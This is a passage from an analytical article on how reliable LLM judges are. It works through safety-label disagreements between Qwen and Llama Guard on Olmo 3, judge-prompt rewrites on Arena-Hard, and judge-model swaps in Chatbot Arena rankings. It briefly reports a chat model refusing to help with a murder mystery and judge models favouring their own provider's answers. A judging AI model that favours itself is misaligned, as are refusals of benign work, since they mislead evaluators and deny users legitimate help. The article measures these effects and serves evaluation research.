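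The base model's near-zero kappa means that Qwen was hardly more likely to label an answer harmful if Llama Guard had flagged it. Kappa can be misleadingly low when harmful answers are rare. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.21 in a pilot where about 1% of answers were unsafe, and 0.88 in a later experiment where about 4% were. Rarity is less likely to explain the low kappa here, because Qwen labelled 22% of the base model's answers as harmful.

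Other work also suggests that the judges measure different things. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests, tested how well judges decide whether an answer fulfils the request. Llama Guard 2, an earlier classifier, reached only 40.8% agreement with people, while judges fine-tuned on examples of the task exceeded 80%. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compared Llama-Guard-3-8B with a larger Qwen model and attributed their disagreements to different criteria. The paper added that agreement alone cannot show which labels are correct.

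### How a long continuation can change the label

The difference matters more for base models because they tend to keep writing. Here the base model's answers were typically 433 tokens long, and the chat model's were typically 31.

Suppose a user asks for a short summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. The base model repeats the request, adds two essay questions, and then writes a made-up web forum post recommending a double dose of a common painkiller if a headache persists. Under Qwen's instructions, this is a meta-completion or an off-topic answer, since the user never asked for medical advice. Llama Guard could reasonably flag it as harmful, because its hazard categories include specialised advice. If the chat model summarises the novel, neither judge should label its answer harmful, so only Llama Guard would record a safety gap between the two models on this task.

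Length alone could produce a large gap of this kind. An answer of 433 tokens is about 14 times as long as one of 31. If each stretch of 31 tokens had an independent 2% chance of containing something that Llama Guard flags, it would flag 2% of the short answers and

1 − 0.98¹⁴ = 25%

of the long ones. A judge that considers only whether the answer provides what the user requested should be much less sensitive to length.

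But Llama Guard's labels can also count against the chat model, which refuses more often and so has more refusals that mention a dangerous subject. These two effects work in opposite directions, so we can't predict from the criteria alone whether the base–chat gap will be larger or smaller than under Qwen.

### What the second judge tested

For the chat model, Llama Guard flagged 38 answers as harmful in the evaluation frame, 45 in the deployment frame and 41 in the neutral frame. Qwen's counts were 10, 20 and 18. Both judges flagged the fewest answers in the evaluation frame, but Llama Guard's counts for the evaluation and deployment frames differ by only seven answers out of 280, and the researchers don't report a significance test for that difference.

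They do report how the frame's effect differs between the base and chat models. The next table uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a judge calls an answer harmful. Positive numbers mean that the judge called more answers harmful in the evaluation frame than in the deployment frame. The Llama Guard values for each model are estimates based on the published counts and the reported difference.

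| | Qwen | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +0.32 | about +0.16 |
| Chat model | −0.73 | about −0.20 |
| Base minus chat | +1.06 | +0.36 |

With Llama Guard's labels, the reversal has the same direction but is about a third of the size and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.159). This p-value is not directly comparable with the 0.025 from Qwen's labels, because the Qwen test compared the evaluation frame with the neutral frame, not with the deployment frame. The comparisons between the Olmo 3 chat model and four other chat models also weakened. Three of the four differences in harmful compliance were significant with Qwen's labels, but only one was with Llama Guard's.

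The researchers labelled the base model's answers with Llama Guard, the second judge, but did not publish how many it flagged or a test of the overall difference between the two models. The falls of 13 to 23 points in harmful compliance are therefore based on Qwen's labels alone. Llama Guard flagged 124 of the chat model's answers, so the overall gap would reverse if it flagged fewer than 124 of the base model's 840. Qwen's count of 185 is a poor guide to whether it did, because the two judges' labels are only weakly related.

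The missing comparison would also depend on how the researchers treated empty answers. Llama Guard initially marked 45% of them as unsafe, apparently because the user's request was harmful and there was nothing else to classify. The researchers sensibly changed these labels to safe, because an empty answer contains no unsafe text. But if the chat model had about 214 empty answers, this correction removed roughly 96 unsafe labels and lowered its unsafe rate by 11 percentage points.

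### Three evaluators on a larger set of requests

Judges often disagree about individual answers but produce similar average trends, as *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports for three safety judges. For Olmo 3, there is more direct evidence that the main effect of post-training remains when the judging criterion changes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, another safety benchmark.

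Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer was unsafe. SORRY-Bench's own judge measured how often the model fulfilled the requests, and Llama Guard 2 supplied the unsafe rates for a safety grade on AILuminate. The table shows the base model, the three stages of the chat model and one RL-Zero version, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. All numbers are percentages, and lower is safer.

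| Version | SORRY-Bench, Haiku | SORRY-Bench, own judge | AILuminate, Haiku | AILuminate, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 55.4 | 35.4 | Poor |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 14.2 | 4.8 | Very Good |
| Preference optimisation | 5.3 | 24.9 | 8.9 | Very Good |
| Final chat model | 3.9 | 24.1 | 9.8 | Good |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3 | 18.1 | 13.9 | Good |

All three evaluators rate the final chat model as much safer than the base model. On SORRY-Bench, the gap in the rate of unsafe answers is 35 points with Haiku and 31 with the benchmark's own judge. The ratios differ more, with the base model's rate ten times the chat model's under Haiku but only 2.3 times under the other judge. A claim that post-training removed 90% of unsafe answers would therefore depend heavily on using Haiku as the judge.

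Llama Guard 2 is the most relevant here because it classifies the content of answers, much as Llama Guard 3 does. Two other models in the same study, with unsafe rates of 5.8% and 10.1%, were both graded Fair, so the Olmo 3 base model's rate must be above 10.1% and the final chat model's below 5.8%. The chat model is therefore safer under this criterion too, though by an unknown margin. Llama Guard 3 would probably also rate the chat model safer on the 20 tasks, but the requests and the classifier version are different.

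The evaluators also agree that supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement and that the final model is somewhat less safe than it was after that first step. But on SORRY-Bench, Haiku rates the final chat model as safer than the RL-Zero version, while the benchmark's own judge rates it as less safe.

The larger sample still has the problem of comparing a base model with a chat model. Latif and colleagues gave the base model a plain text-completion prompt and the later versions their chat templates. They also counted empty answers as safe in their Haiku results but don't report how many of the Olmo 3 answers were empty. If the chat model gave empty answers as often as in the smaller experiment, those answers would account for a good part of its low unsafe rate.

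## Rewriting the judge's instructions on Arena-Hard

Qwen and Llama Guard labelled Olmo 3's answers differently partly because they used different definitions of harm, but they were also different models. To isolate the effect of instructions, Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, gave a single judge the same 500 pairs of answers under eight sets of instructions. Both answers in each pair came from chat models, so the experiment measures how much instructions can change a verdict but doesn't measure a gap between base and chat models.

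### Eight sets of instructions

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the makers of the Arena-Hard benchmark used language models to pick difficult prompts from large collections of user conversations. The first version had two prompts from each of 250 topics, according to its publisher, Arena. Yorke used the 500 hard prompts of version 2.0, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics.

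The answers came from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. Yorke chose this pair because its published result is close to 50%, which makes changes of winner easier to see. Such changes are probably also more common with this pair than with two models of very different quality.

GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. It chose one of five labels each time, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke coded the labels from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring GPT-4.1 mini, and averaged the two orders to get a value s for each prompt. The total score is then

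score = 50 + 25 · (average of s),

and the outcome on a prompt is a win for GPT-4.1 mini if s is positive, a win for o3-mini if it is negative, and a tie if it is zero.

The instructions varied in three ways. The first was the judging criteria, which were either Arena-Hard's own or Yorke's alternative. Arena-Hard's criteria tell the judge to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes, and then consider helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity and missing information. Yorke's put correctness first and tell the judge to rate a more helpful but less correct answer lower. The second was whether the judge reasoned in writing before its verdict or gave only the label. The third was whether the prompt included a sentence describing the request as a coding-assistance task.

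These rewrites change several things at once. With Arena-Hard's criteria, for example, the label-only version also drops the judge's own answer and the instruction to correct mistakes, so its effect can't be attributed to hiding the reasoning alone.

Yorke used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero and ran all eight combinations twice on the same day, and the default a third time. The table compares each combination with the default. Test–retest disagreement is the share of outcomes that change when the same instructions are rerun.

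| Instructions | Score | Change in score | Outcomes changed (%) | Own test–retest disagreement (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.45 | – | – | 21.2 | – |
| Coding description added | 53.87 | +0.47 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | −0.49 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.09 | −0.35 | 28.2 | 19.3 | 7.9 |
| Label only | 49.36 | −4.09 | 41.6 | 5.6 | 28.2 |
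| Label only, coding description | 49.92 | −3.52 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.48 | −3.96 | 46.6 | 2.0 | 35.0 |
| All three changes | 49.74 | −3.71 | 44.3 | 3.4 | 32.0 |

### Running the same instructions again

The three default runs scored 52.8, 54.2 and 53.5, so repeating the experiment changed the total score by about one point. But the outcome differed between two of these runs on an average of 21.2% of prompts. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

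Even at temperature zero, a model running on a shared server doesn't always produce the same text. The usual explanation is that tiny rounding differences, which depend on what else the server is processing, occasionally change which token is most probable. If the judge writes out its reasoning, one different token can change the rest of the argument. This would explain why the label-only setups gave different verdicts on repeat runs for only 2.0% to 7.0% of prompts, though Yorke did not test the cause.

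In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four other judges ten times each on unchanged answers and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts differed from run to run, compared with Yorke's 21.2%. Three differences in design probably explain part of the gap. Yorke compares two closely matched models, combines two calls to the judge into each outcome, and counts a tie in one order with a slight preference in the other as a win. The last difference matters little, since counting such prompts as ties lowers Yorke's figure only to 19.3%.

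The unstable verdicts are mostly close calls. Yorke measured the strength of the judge's preference in one default run, then counted changes in outcome between the other two. 43.4% of outcomes changed where s had been zero, compared with about 5% where it had been 1.5 or 2. The win switched from one model to the other on only 2.0% of all prompts.

One of the unstable verdicts concerned a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both submissions on them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three. In a May run, the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. An August run with the same instructions reversed that verdict, and the judge had also preferred the working program when given the accuracy-first instructions. This single case doesn't show how often a wrong answer wins, but it does show that an unstable verdict can involve correctness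 as well as taste.

### Subtracting test–retest disagreement

If a fifth of outcomes change when the instructions stay the same, the 26.9% that changed under the accuracy-first instructions cannot all be due to those instructions. Yorke subtracts the average test–retest disagreement of the two setups being compared:

26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) / 2 = 26.9 − 20.25 ≈ 6.7 percentage points.

Rerunning alone would therefore produce about three quarters of the raw figure. The 95% interval for the excess is 4.4 to 9.1 points, so rewriting the instructions did have some effect.

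A little algebra shows what kind of effect this is. Suppose that on a given prompt the default setup produces outcome k (win, tie or loss) with probability p_k, and the accuracy-first setup with probability q_k. Two default runs agree with probability Σp_k², two accuracy-first runs with probability Σq_k², and one run of each with probability Σp_k·q_k. Subtracting as above leaves

excess = ½ · Σ(p_k − q_k)², averaged over prompts.

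This is zero only if the two setups give every prompt the same probabilities. Because the differences are squared, an excess of 6.7 points could come from large changes on a few prompts or smaller changes on many. The new instructions might completely change the outcome on one prompt in fifteen and have no effect on the rest, or they might shift about 26 percentage points of probability between, say, a win and a tie on every prompt (0.26² ≈ 0.067).

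The formula also counts a gain in consistency as an effect. If the default judge declares a win 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time on a prompt, while a label-only judge always declares a win, the most common verdict is the same, but the excess is 40 − (48 + 0)/2 = 16 points. Some of the large excess for the label-only setups must come from this, because they are much more repeatable than the default. Measured against the default's test–retest disagreement alone, the label-only excess falls from 28.2 to 20.5 points, which is still large.

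The coding description had the weakest effect. On the coding prompts, where the description is true, the excess was 2.2 points and could easily be zero, so telling the judge something accurate about the task made no clear difference. On the mathematics prompts, where the description is false, the excess was 5.5 points.

### Stable totals and unstable ranks

The total barely moves under the accuracy-first instructions because the changes go in both directions, as they do when the default instructions are rerun. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Moving one prompt by one step, such as from a slight win to a tie, changes the total by 25/497, or 0.05 points. If all 105 had moved one step in the same direction, the total would have shifted by 5.3 points. With the split of 56 to 49, one-step moves would shift it by about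 a third of a point.

The actual difference between those two runs was 1.21 points, because some prompts moved by more than one step and others became stronger or weaker wins without changing outcome. The 95% interval for this difference is 0.05 to 2.39 points, which accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between runs. If a researcher had changed one word of the instructions between the runs, they could have reported a statistically significant effect of that word.

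Under the label-only instructions, the changes did not cancel out, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 53.45 with the default to 49.36. The verdict changed to a tie on 31.4% of prompts, from a tie to a win for one model on 6.2%, and from one winner to the other on 4.0%. Extra ties alone would have moved the score towards 50 but not past it, so GPT-4.1 mini must have lost more ground than o3-mini did. It scored above 52 in all four setups with written reasoning and just below 50 in all four without. The label-only scores are too close to 50 to show that o3-mini is better, but someone using only those scores would not have concluded that GPT-4.1 mini was ahead.

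Rank is less stable than the total. Yorke also scored the three default runs by Arena-Hard's own method and ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models with published results. It came 11th, 7th and 11th. Several models were within about two points of it, so a shift of a point or so was enough to move it past four of them.

Even a perfectly repeatable judge would leave some closely ranked models indistinguishable. Ayyagari estimated that two to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten models were statistically indistinguishable, depending on the judge, mainly because a benchmark contains a limited number of prompts. With Ayyagari's main judge, though, no model's overall win or loss against the fixed reference model changed across ten runs.

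### Rewording an instruction and changing what it asks

Yorke's accuracy-first instructions change what the judge should value, but merely rephrasing instructions should have no effect. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this with 25 judges and 880 items, giving each judge two instructions that differed only in wording. In one pair, the first instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether it was "accurate". The judges also answered each wording twice, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement between repeated answers, as Yorke did.

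Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 3.4 percentage points when judges chose the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers, and 5.7 when they decided whether a statement was true. Agreement fell by 18.1 percentage points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Much of that drop comes from having five ratings to choose from, since most of the disagreements were between adjacent ratings. When the researchers merged the ratings into high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 percentage points.

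The 4.5-point figure for choosing between answers comes from the task most like Yorke's experiment, and it is not far below the 6.7 points for the accuracy-first instructions. But Bellibatlu and colleagues used only comparisons in which human voters had a clear favourite, and their judges could not declare a tie. Rewording would probably matter more on closer pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 trials. That test used only ten questions and two judges.

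JudgeSense also suggests that Yorke's excesses may be too low. If a judge's verdicts already vary between identical runs, rewording the prompt has less room to lower agreement, so subtracting the disagreement between repeats can hide the effect of wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent program instead of calling it directly, agreement between repeats on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. They do not interpret results when agreement between repeats is below 90%. Repeated runs of Yorke's default setup agree on only about 79% of outcomes, so a small excess there is weak evidence that the judge is insensitive to its instructions.

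Changing the meaning of the instructions usually affects verdicts more than rewording them does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked judges whether an AI agent had followed a written safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed at most 9.1% of verdicts beyond the share that changed on a rerun. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about equally strongly to both kinds of change, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Ambiguous cases made up half of their main sample but only about a tenth of the benchmark it came from, so verdicts are probably more stable in ordinary use.

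A judge can also be stable because it does not follow its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion in 1,000 grading tasks about health conversations, so a judge following the instructions should have reversed its verdict. The judge kept its verdict in 83.2% of cases for one model's answers and 67.8% for another's. When the score hardly moves under new criteria, as in Yorke's accuracy-first setup, the judge may be reliable or it may not be applying the new criteria. The excess of 6.7 points suggests that GPT-4.1 applied them to some extent.

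### Why wording can move a total by 24 points

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found much larger changes in totals than Yorke did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six chat models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using twelve judging prompts with the same definition of harm. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Zhang ran each prompt only once, but changes between identical runs tend to cancel out and are unlikely to explain a 24-point difference.

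The grading format probably explains much of the contrast with Arena-Hard. When a judge grades answers one at a time, a wording that makes it stricter raises every model's harmful rate. For five of the six models, the same one of three wordings produced the highest rate every time. In a pairwise comparison, a stricter judge is stricter about both answers, so much of the effect cancels out.

The effect of the judging prompt does not necessarily cancel out when one single-answer score is subtracted from another. GPT-4.1's harmful rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2% under all twelve prompts, but DeepSeek V3's varied much more, so the gap between them ranged from 10 to 32 points. GPT-4.1 was safer under every prompt. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates, and which of them was safer depended on the prompt. Much of the variation came from requests involving copyrighted text, where it is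 often debatable whether an answer is harmful. The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for those requests and by no more than 5.4 points in any other category.

### Easy verdicts and doubtful ones

The most reassuring results come from tasks with clear answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten judges the correct answers, and all 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort produced the same verdict on 429 of 600 items. Changing only the level of detail in the prompt switched 2.5% of verdicts, and changing only the judge model switched 4.1%. They did not rerun identical setups to see how many verdicts switch by chance. However, lowering the reasoning effort, which had no significant effect, also switched 2.0%, so little of the 2.5% may be due to the prompt.

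On the 47 items the researchers call ambiguous, changing the prompt's level of detail switched 17.5% of verdicts, and changing the judge model switched 36.5%. This result is partly circular, because they defined an item as ambiguous if fewer than 90% of the combinations agreed on it. Yorke avoided that problem by using a separate run to measure how close each call was, and found the same pattern.

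Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of judge model is the main source of variation. That fits their correct-or-incorrect task, but when the judges rated how toxic a sentence was, changing the rating scale moved the average more (0.19 points on a seven-point scale) than changing the model did (0.15 points).

Averaging also hid errors in their rating tasks. The judges' average ratings differed from the human average by only 0.11 points because ratings that were too high offset others that were too low. On individual sentences, the typical error was 0.37 points for sentiment and more than 0.5 in most setups for toxicity.

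Combining several judges does not make every verdict reliable either. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) gave five judges three rubrics, each with the answers in both orders: a standard rubric, a strict one that rejects any answer with a material error, and one that tells the judges to check the evidence first. In one item, a user asks for an eight-character password, and one of the two answers has ten characters. With the standard rubric, the majority of judges chose the wrong answer on 37% of items in a test of instruction following.

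Ba and colleagues combine the judges' uncertainty, disagreement with one another and sensitivity to these changes into a risk score. Keeping only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk reduced the error rate to 24%, so identifying doubtful verdicts is useful, but many errors remain among the rest. Ba and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed when only the rubric changed, so their experiment can't be compared directly with Yorke's.

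### Narrow gaps, wide gaps and single answers

In a pairwise comparison, one model's gain is the other's loss, so a change in the score changes the gap by twice as much. GPT-4.1 mini leads by 6.9 points under the default instructions but trails by 1.3 with labels alone. That change of about 8 points is larger than most of the gaps in AI2 Mosaic's pairwise comparisons of prompted base models with chat models, for which the judging prompt is unknown. Rerunning the default instructions moved the gap by between 1 and 2.4 points. The chat version of Mistral-7B led on factuality by 2.4 points in AI2 Mosaic's comparisons, so which model led could depend on the judge's instructions or on which run AI2 Mosaic published.

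Rewriting the judge's instructions is much less likely to change the conclusion when the gap between the models is wide. Hewitt and colleagues' unprompted base model won 2.4% of comparisons with its lightly fine-tuned version, so a shift of four points could not have changed the conclusion. The shift would probably also have been smaller, because the strongest preferences are the least likely to change. Yorke expects verdicts to be more stable for models of very different quality, but tested only one closely matched pair.

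Claims about individual answers are weaker than either. Lin and colleagues use single scored answers, such as the refusal to help with a murder mystery, to illustrate what post-training does. The scores in that example are far apart, so the difference might well remain if the judge ran again. But a researcher might list the questions on which a chat model did worse than its base model, perhaps to study what it has forgotten. That list relies on many verdicts, and a fair number of the close ones could change in a second run.

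Judging criteria could still matter for base–chat gaps, even though the accuracy-first instructions had only a small effect. The changes they caused cancelled out in a comparison of two chat models answering coding and mathematics questions. If a chat model leads its base model mainly on style, putting accuracy first would consistently favour the base model, and the changes would add up.

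## Replacing the judge model in a ranking of nine chat systems

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) changed the judge model and kept its instructions the same, the reverse of what Yorke did. They gave five judge models the same 4,000 pairs of answers. A person had already voted on each pair, so they could compare each judge's ranking with a human one. The study shows how far changing only the judge can move a comparison, but it doesn't measure a base–chat gap because all nine systems in the ranking are chat models.

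### The battles and the judges

Han and Kim started with a public set of about 136,000 Chatbot Arena battles from April to July 2025, each consisting of a user's request, two anonymous answers and the user's vote. They kept only single-turn conversations in which the user chose a winner rather than voting for a tie or "both bad". The sample covered 33 pairs drawn from nine frequently used systems, with 111 to 183 battles per pair. They used 1,000 of these 5,000 battles to test their procedure and the rest for their results.

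Three of the judges are low-cost models from different providers: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. The other two, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, are larger Anthropic models. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and, each time, chose the answer that better served the user's request or called a tie. If the two verdicts didn't pick the same system, the battle counted as a tie.

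Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing the prompt, hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the main results. Earlier researchers had reported that judges often disagree with people about individual answers but still rank systems in roughly the same order. Based on this, Han and Kim predicted that, across the judges, the median agreement with individual votes (Cohen's kappa) would be below 0.6 and the median correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's tau) would be above 0.8.

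### From verdicts to a ranking

To turn wins and losses into a ranking, Han and Kim used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength θ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

Two systems of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a difference of 0.7 gives the stronger one about a 67% chance. The fitted strengths make the observed results most probable. The model can rank two systems that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. Ties count as half a win for each side.

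Kendall's tau then compares two rankings by counting pairs. Nine systems form 36 pairs. If D of them are in opposite orders in the two rankings,

τ = (36 − 2D) / 36.

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

The table gives the results for each judge. The last column covers the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes clearly favour one side. It shows how many of these pairs had a statistically significant winner under the judge, and how many of those winners matched the human votes.

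| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Kendall's tau | Swapped pairs, of 36 | Winners matching the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

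The median tau is 0.67, so the prediction about rankings failed. Han and Kim had planned to include a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They say they dropped it because they did not open another hosting account. The prediction would have failed even with the sixth judge, since a tau of 1 for that judge would have raised the median only to 0.78.

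Luna's ranking is barely related to the human one, since a random order would have a tau of at least 0.17 about three times in ten. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little, so Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting caused the poor agreement. Haiku also ran without reasoning and agreed well with the human ranking, so turning reasoning off isn't enough on its own to cause poor agreement.

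Human votes had no clear winner in 10 of the 33 pairs, so the two swaps under Haiku and Flash-Lite may be within the human ranking's own error.

The kappas make the judges look worse than they are, because the human votes contain no ties and every tie by a judge therefore counts as a disagreement. If the votes were split evenly between the left and right answers, the published figures imply that Luna agreed with the voter on about 54% of the battles in which it picked a winner, and Flash-Lite on about 70%. Low kappas are also common elsewhere. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges and found kappas on MT-Bench 33 to 41 points below the plain agreement rate.

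### Which systems each judge favoured

The swaps affect some of the nine systems more than others. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much higher or lower each judge scored a provider's systems than the voters did in battles against other providers' systems.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
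| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |

Replacing Flash-Lite with Luna would raise the Anthropic systems' average score by about 35 points. Rewriting the instructions in Yorke's experiment had an effect of at most about 4 points. The two studies used different answers and judges, but the gap between these effects is large enough to suggest that the choice of judge can matter far more than the wording of the prompt.

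Voters put the three Anthropic systems in the last three places. Moving all three above five of the other six systems would swap 15 pairs, the same number that Luna swapped in total, so a strong preference for the Anthropic systems could account for nearly all of Luna's disagreement with the human ranking. Opus and Sonnet moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth, which accounts for at least three of their six swaps.

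Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite appear to favour their own provider's systems, while Haiku does the opposite. Flash-Lite's preference may partly be an artefact of noise in the votes. Careless or idiosyncratic votes pull every win rate towards 50%, so a judge with the voters' tastes but less noise would score popular systems higher than the voters did and unpopular ones lower. Voters ranked the Google and OpenAI systems highly and the Anthropic ones last, and Haiku and Flash-Lite both show this pattern for these three providers. Another reason for caution is that Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in the usual way of measuring self-preference. They estimate that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

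Noise can't explain why Opus and Sonnet favour the Anthropic systems, because this preference goes against the voters' ranking. The cause might be favouritism. Larger models might also give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, as Han and Kim suggest, though they did not test this. A vote records what one user liked, so a low tau doesn't show that a judge is wrong.

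### What a second judge adds

Researchers without human votes often check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this check with the three low-cost judges. They accepted a conclusion only if both judges found the same statistically significant winner. The table shows the outcomes for the 23 pairs with a clear human result.

| Judges | Right | Wrong | No conclusion |
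|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Luna alone | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku and Luna | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 7 | 1 | 15 |

Precision, the share of conclusions that are right, averaged 80% for single judges and 90% for pairs of judges. This increase was statistically significant, as Han and Kim had predicted, but all of it came from removing Luna's mistakes. Adding a second judge eliminated six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite did not improve precision, because both made the same single mistake.

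Adding Luna as a check on Haiku made the results worse. The check discarded 15 correct conclusions and kept the only wrong one, so precision fell from 96% to 88%. Coverage, the share of the 23 pairs with any conclusion, fell from 100% to 35%.

Han and Kim point out that a user can't tell these situations apart, since agreement between Haiku and Luna looks the same as agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite. That is true of a single comparison, but the rate of agreement over many comparisons is informative. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, while Haiku and Luna agreed on only 8. From the lower figure, a researcher could tell that Haiku, Luna or both often disagreed with the voters, but not which, and a modest number of human votes could settle that.

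Collecting more verdicts from the same judge is a poor substitute for choosing a better one, because if the judge prefers the system that voters like less, a larger sample makes the wrong result more certain. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles for each pair of systems and checked how often a judge favored the same system as the full set of human votes. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite did so in at least 95% of samples on 22 of the 23 pairs. Samples of human votes needed 50 or more battles to reach 95% on eight of the pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Opus failed to reach 95% at any sample size on 8 pairs, and Luna failed on 16.

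### Shared mistakes or noisy votes

Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Ding (2026) argues in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models can also agree because they share a bias or a memorised shortcut. In Han and Kim's data, all three low-cost judges picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8% of these all three disagreed with the voter. If each judge had disagreed with the voter independently of the others, this would have happened in 3.5% of the battles.

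Han and Kim are careful not to call this shared error. If a voter picked the answer that most readers would consider worse, three good judges would all disagree with the vote at once. A small model shows how far this explanation can go. Suppose that a share ε of votes go against what most readers would prefer, and that each judge independently gets that preference wrong with probability e. Then

P(all three disagree with the vote) = (1 − ε)e³ + ε(1 − e)³.

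With ε = 25% and e = 15%, all three judges would disagree with the vote 15.6% of the time. Each judge would disagree with it 32.5% of the time, and multiplying three such rates gives 3.4%. Both 15.6% and 3.4% are very close to the observed figures, so voter noise alone could produce the whole effect.

If a quarter of votes were that contrary, two voters judging the same battle would agree only about 63% of the time. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two experts who both picked a winner agreed 81% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 11%. With that value and the same rate of disagreement for each judge, the model predicts that all three would disagree with the vote in only about 6% of battles. But those experts often compared models of very different quality, and Arena voters choosing between closely matched systems probably disagree more. The model also treats the three judges as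 equally accurate, which they weren't.

Two of Han and Kim's other results support voter noise as the explanation. It was less common for all three judges to disagree with the voter when the human votes showed a wide gap between the systems. When results were combined for each pair of systems, which averages out the noise in single votes, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion only once.

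A result from Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, is harder to explain this way. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026) reports that judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, for instance, that model would choose them in 68%. In the rest of the analysis, as Han and Kim summarise it, twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

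Suppose a unanimous panel always picks the answer that most people prefer, so that every disagreement comes from the voters. Two voters would then agree on at most about 61% of these battles, even though all twelve models made the same choice. Voters may be that divided, but it seems more likely that the judges also share some preferences that voters lack. Some battles included answers written by the judges themselves, but that can't easily explain why all twelve agreed.

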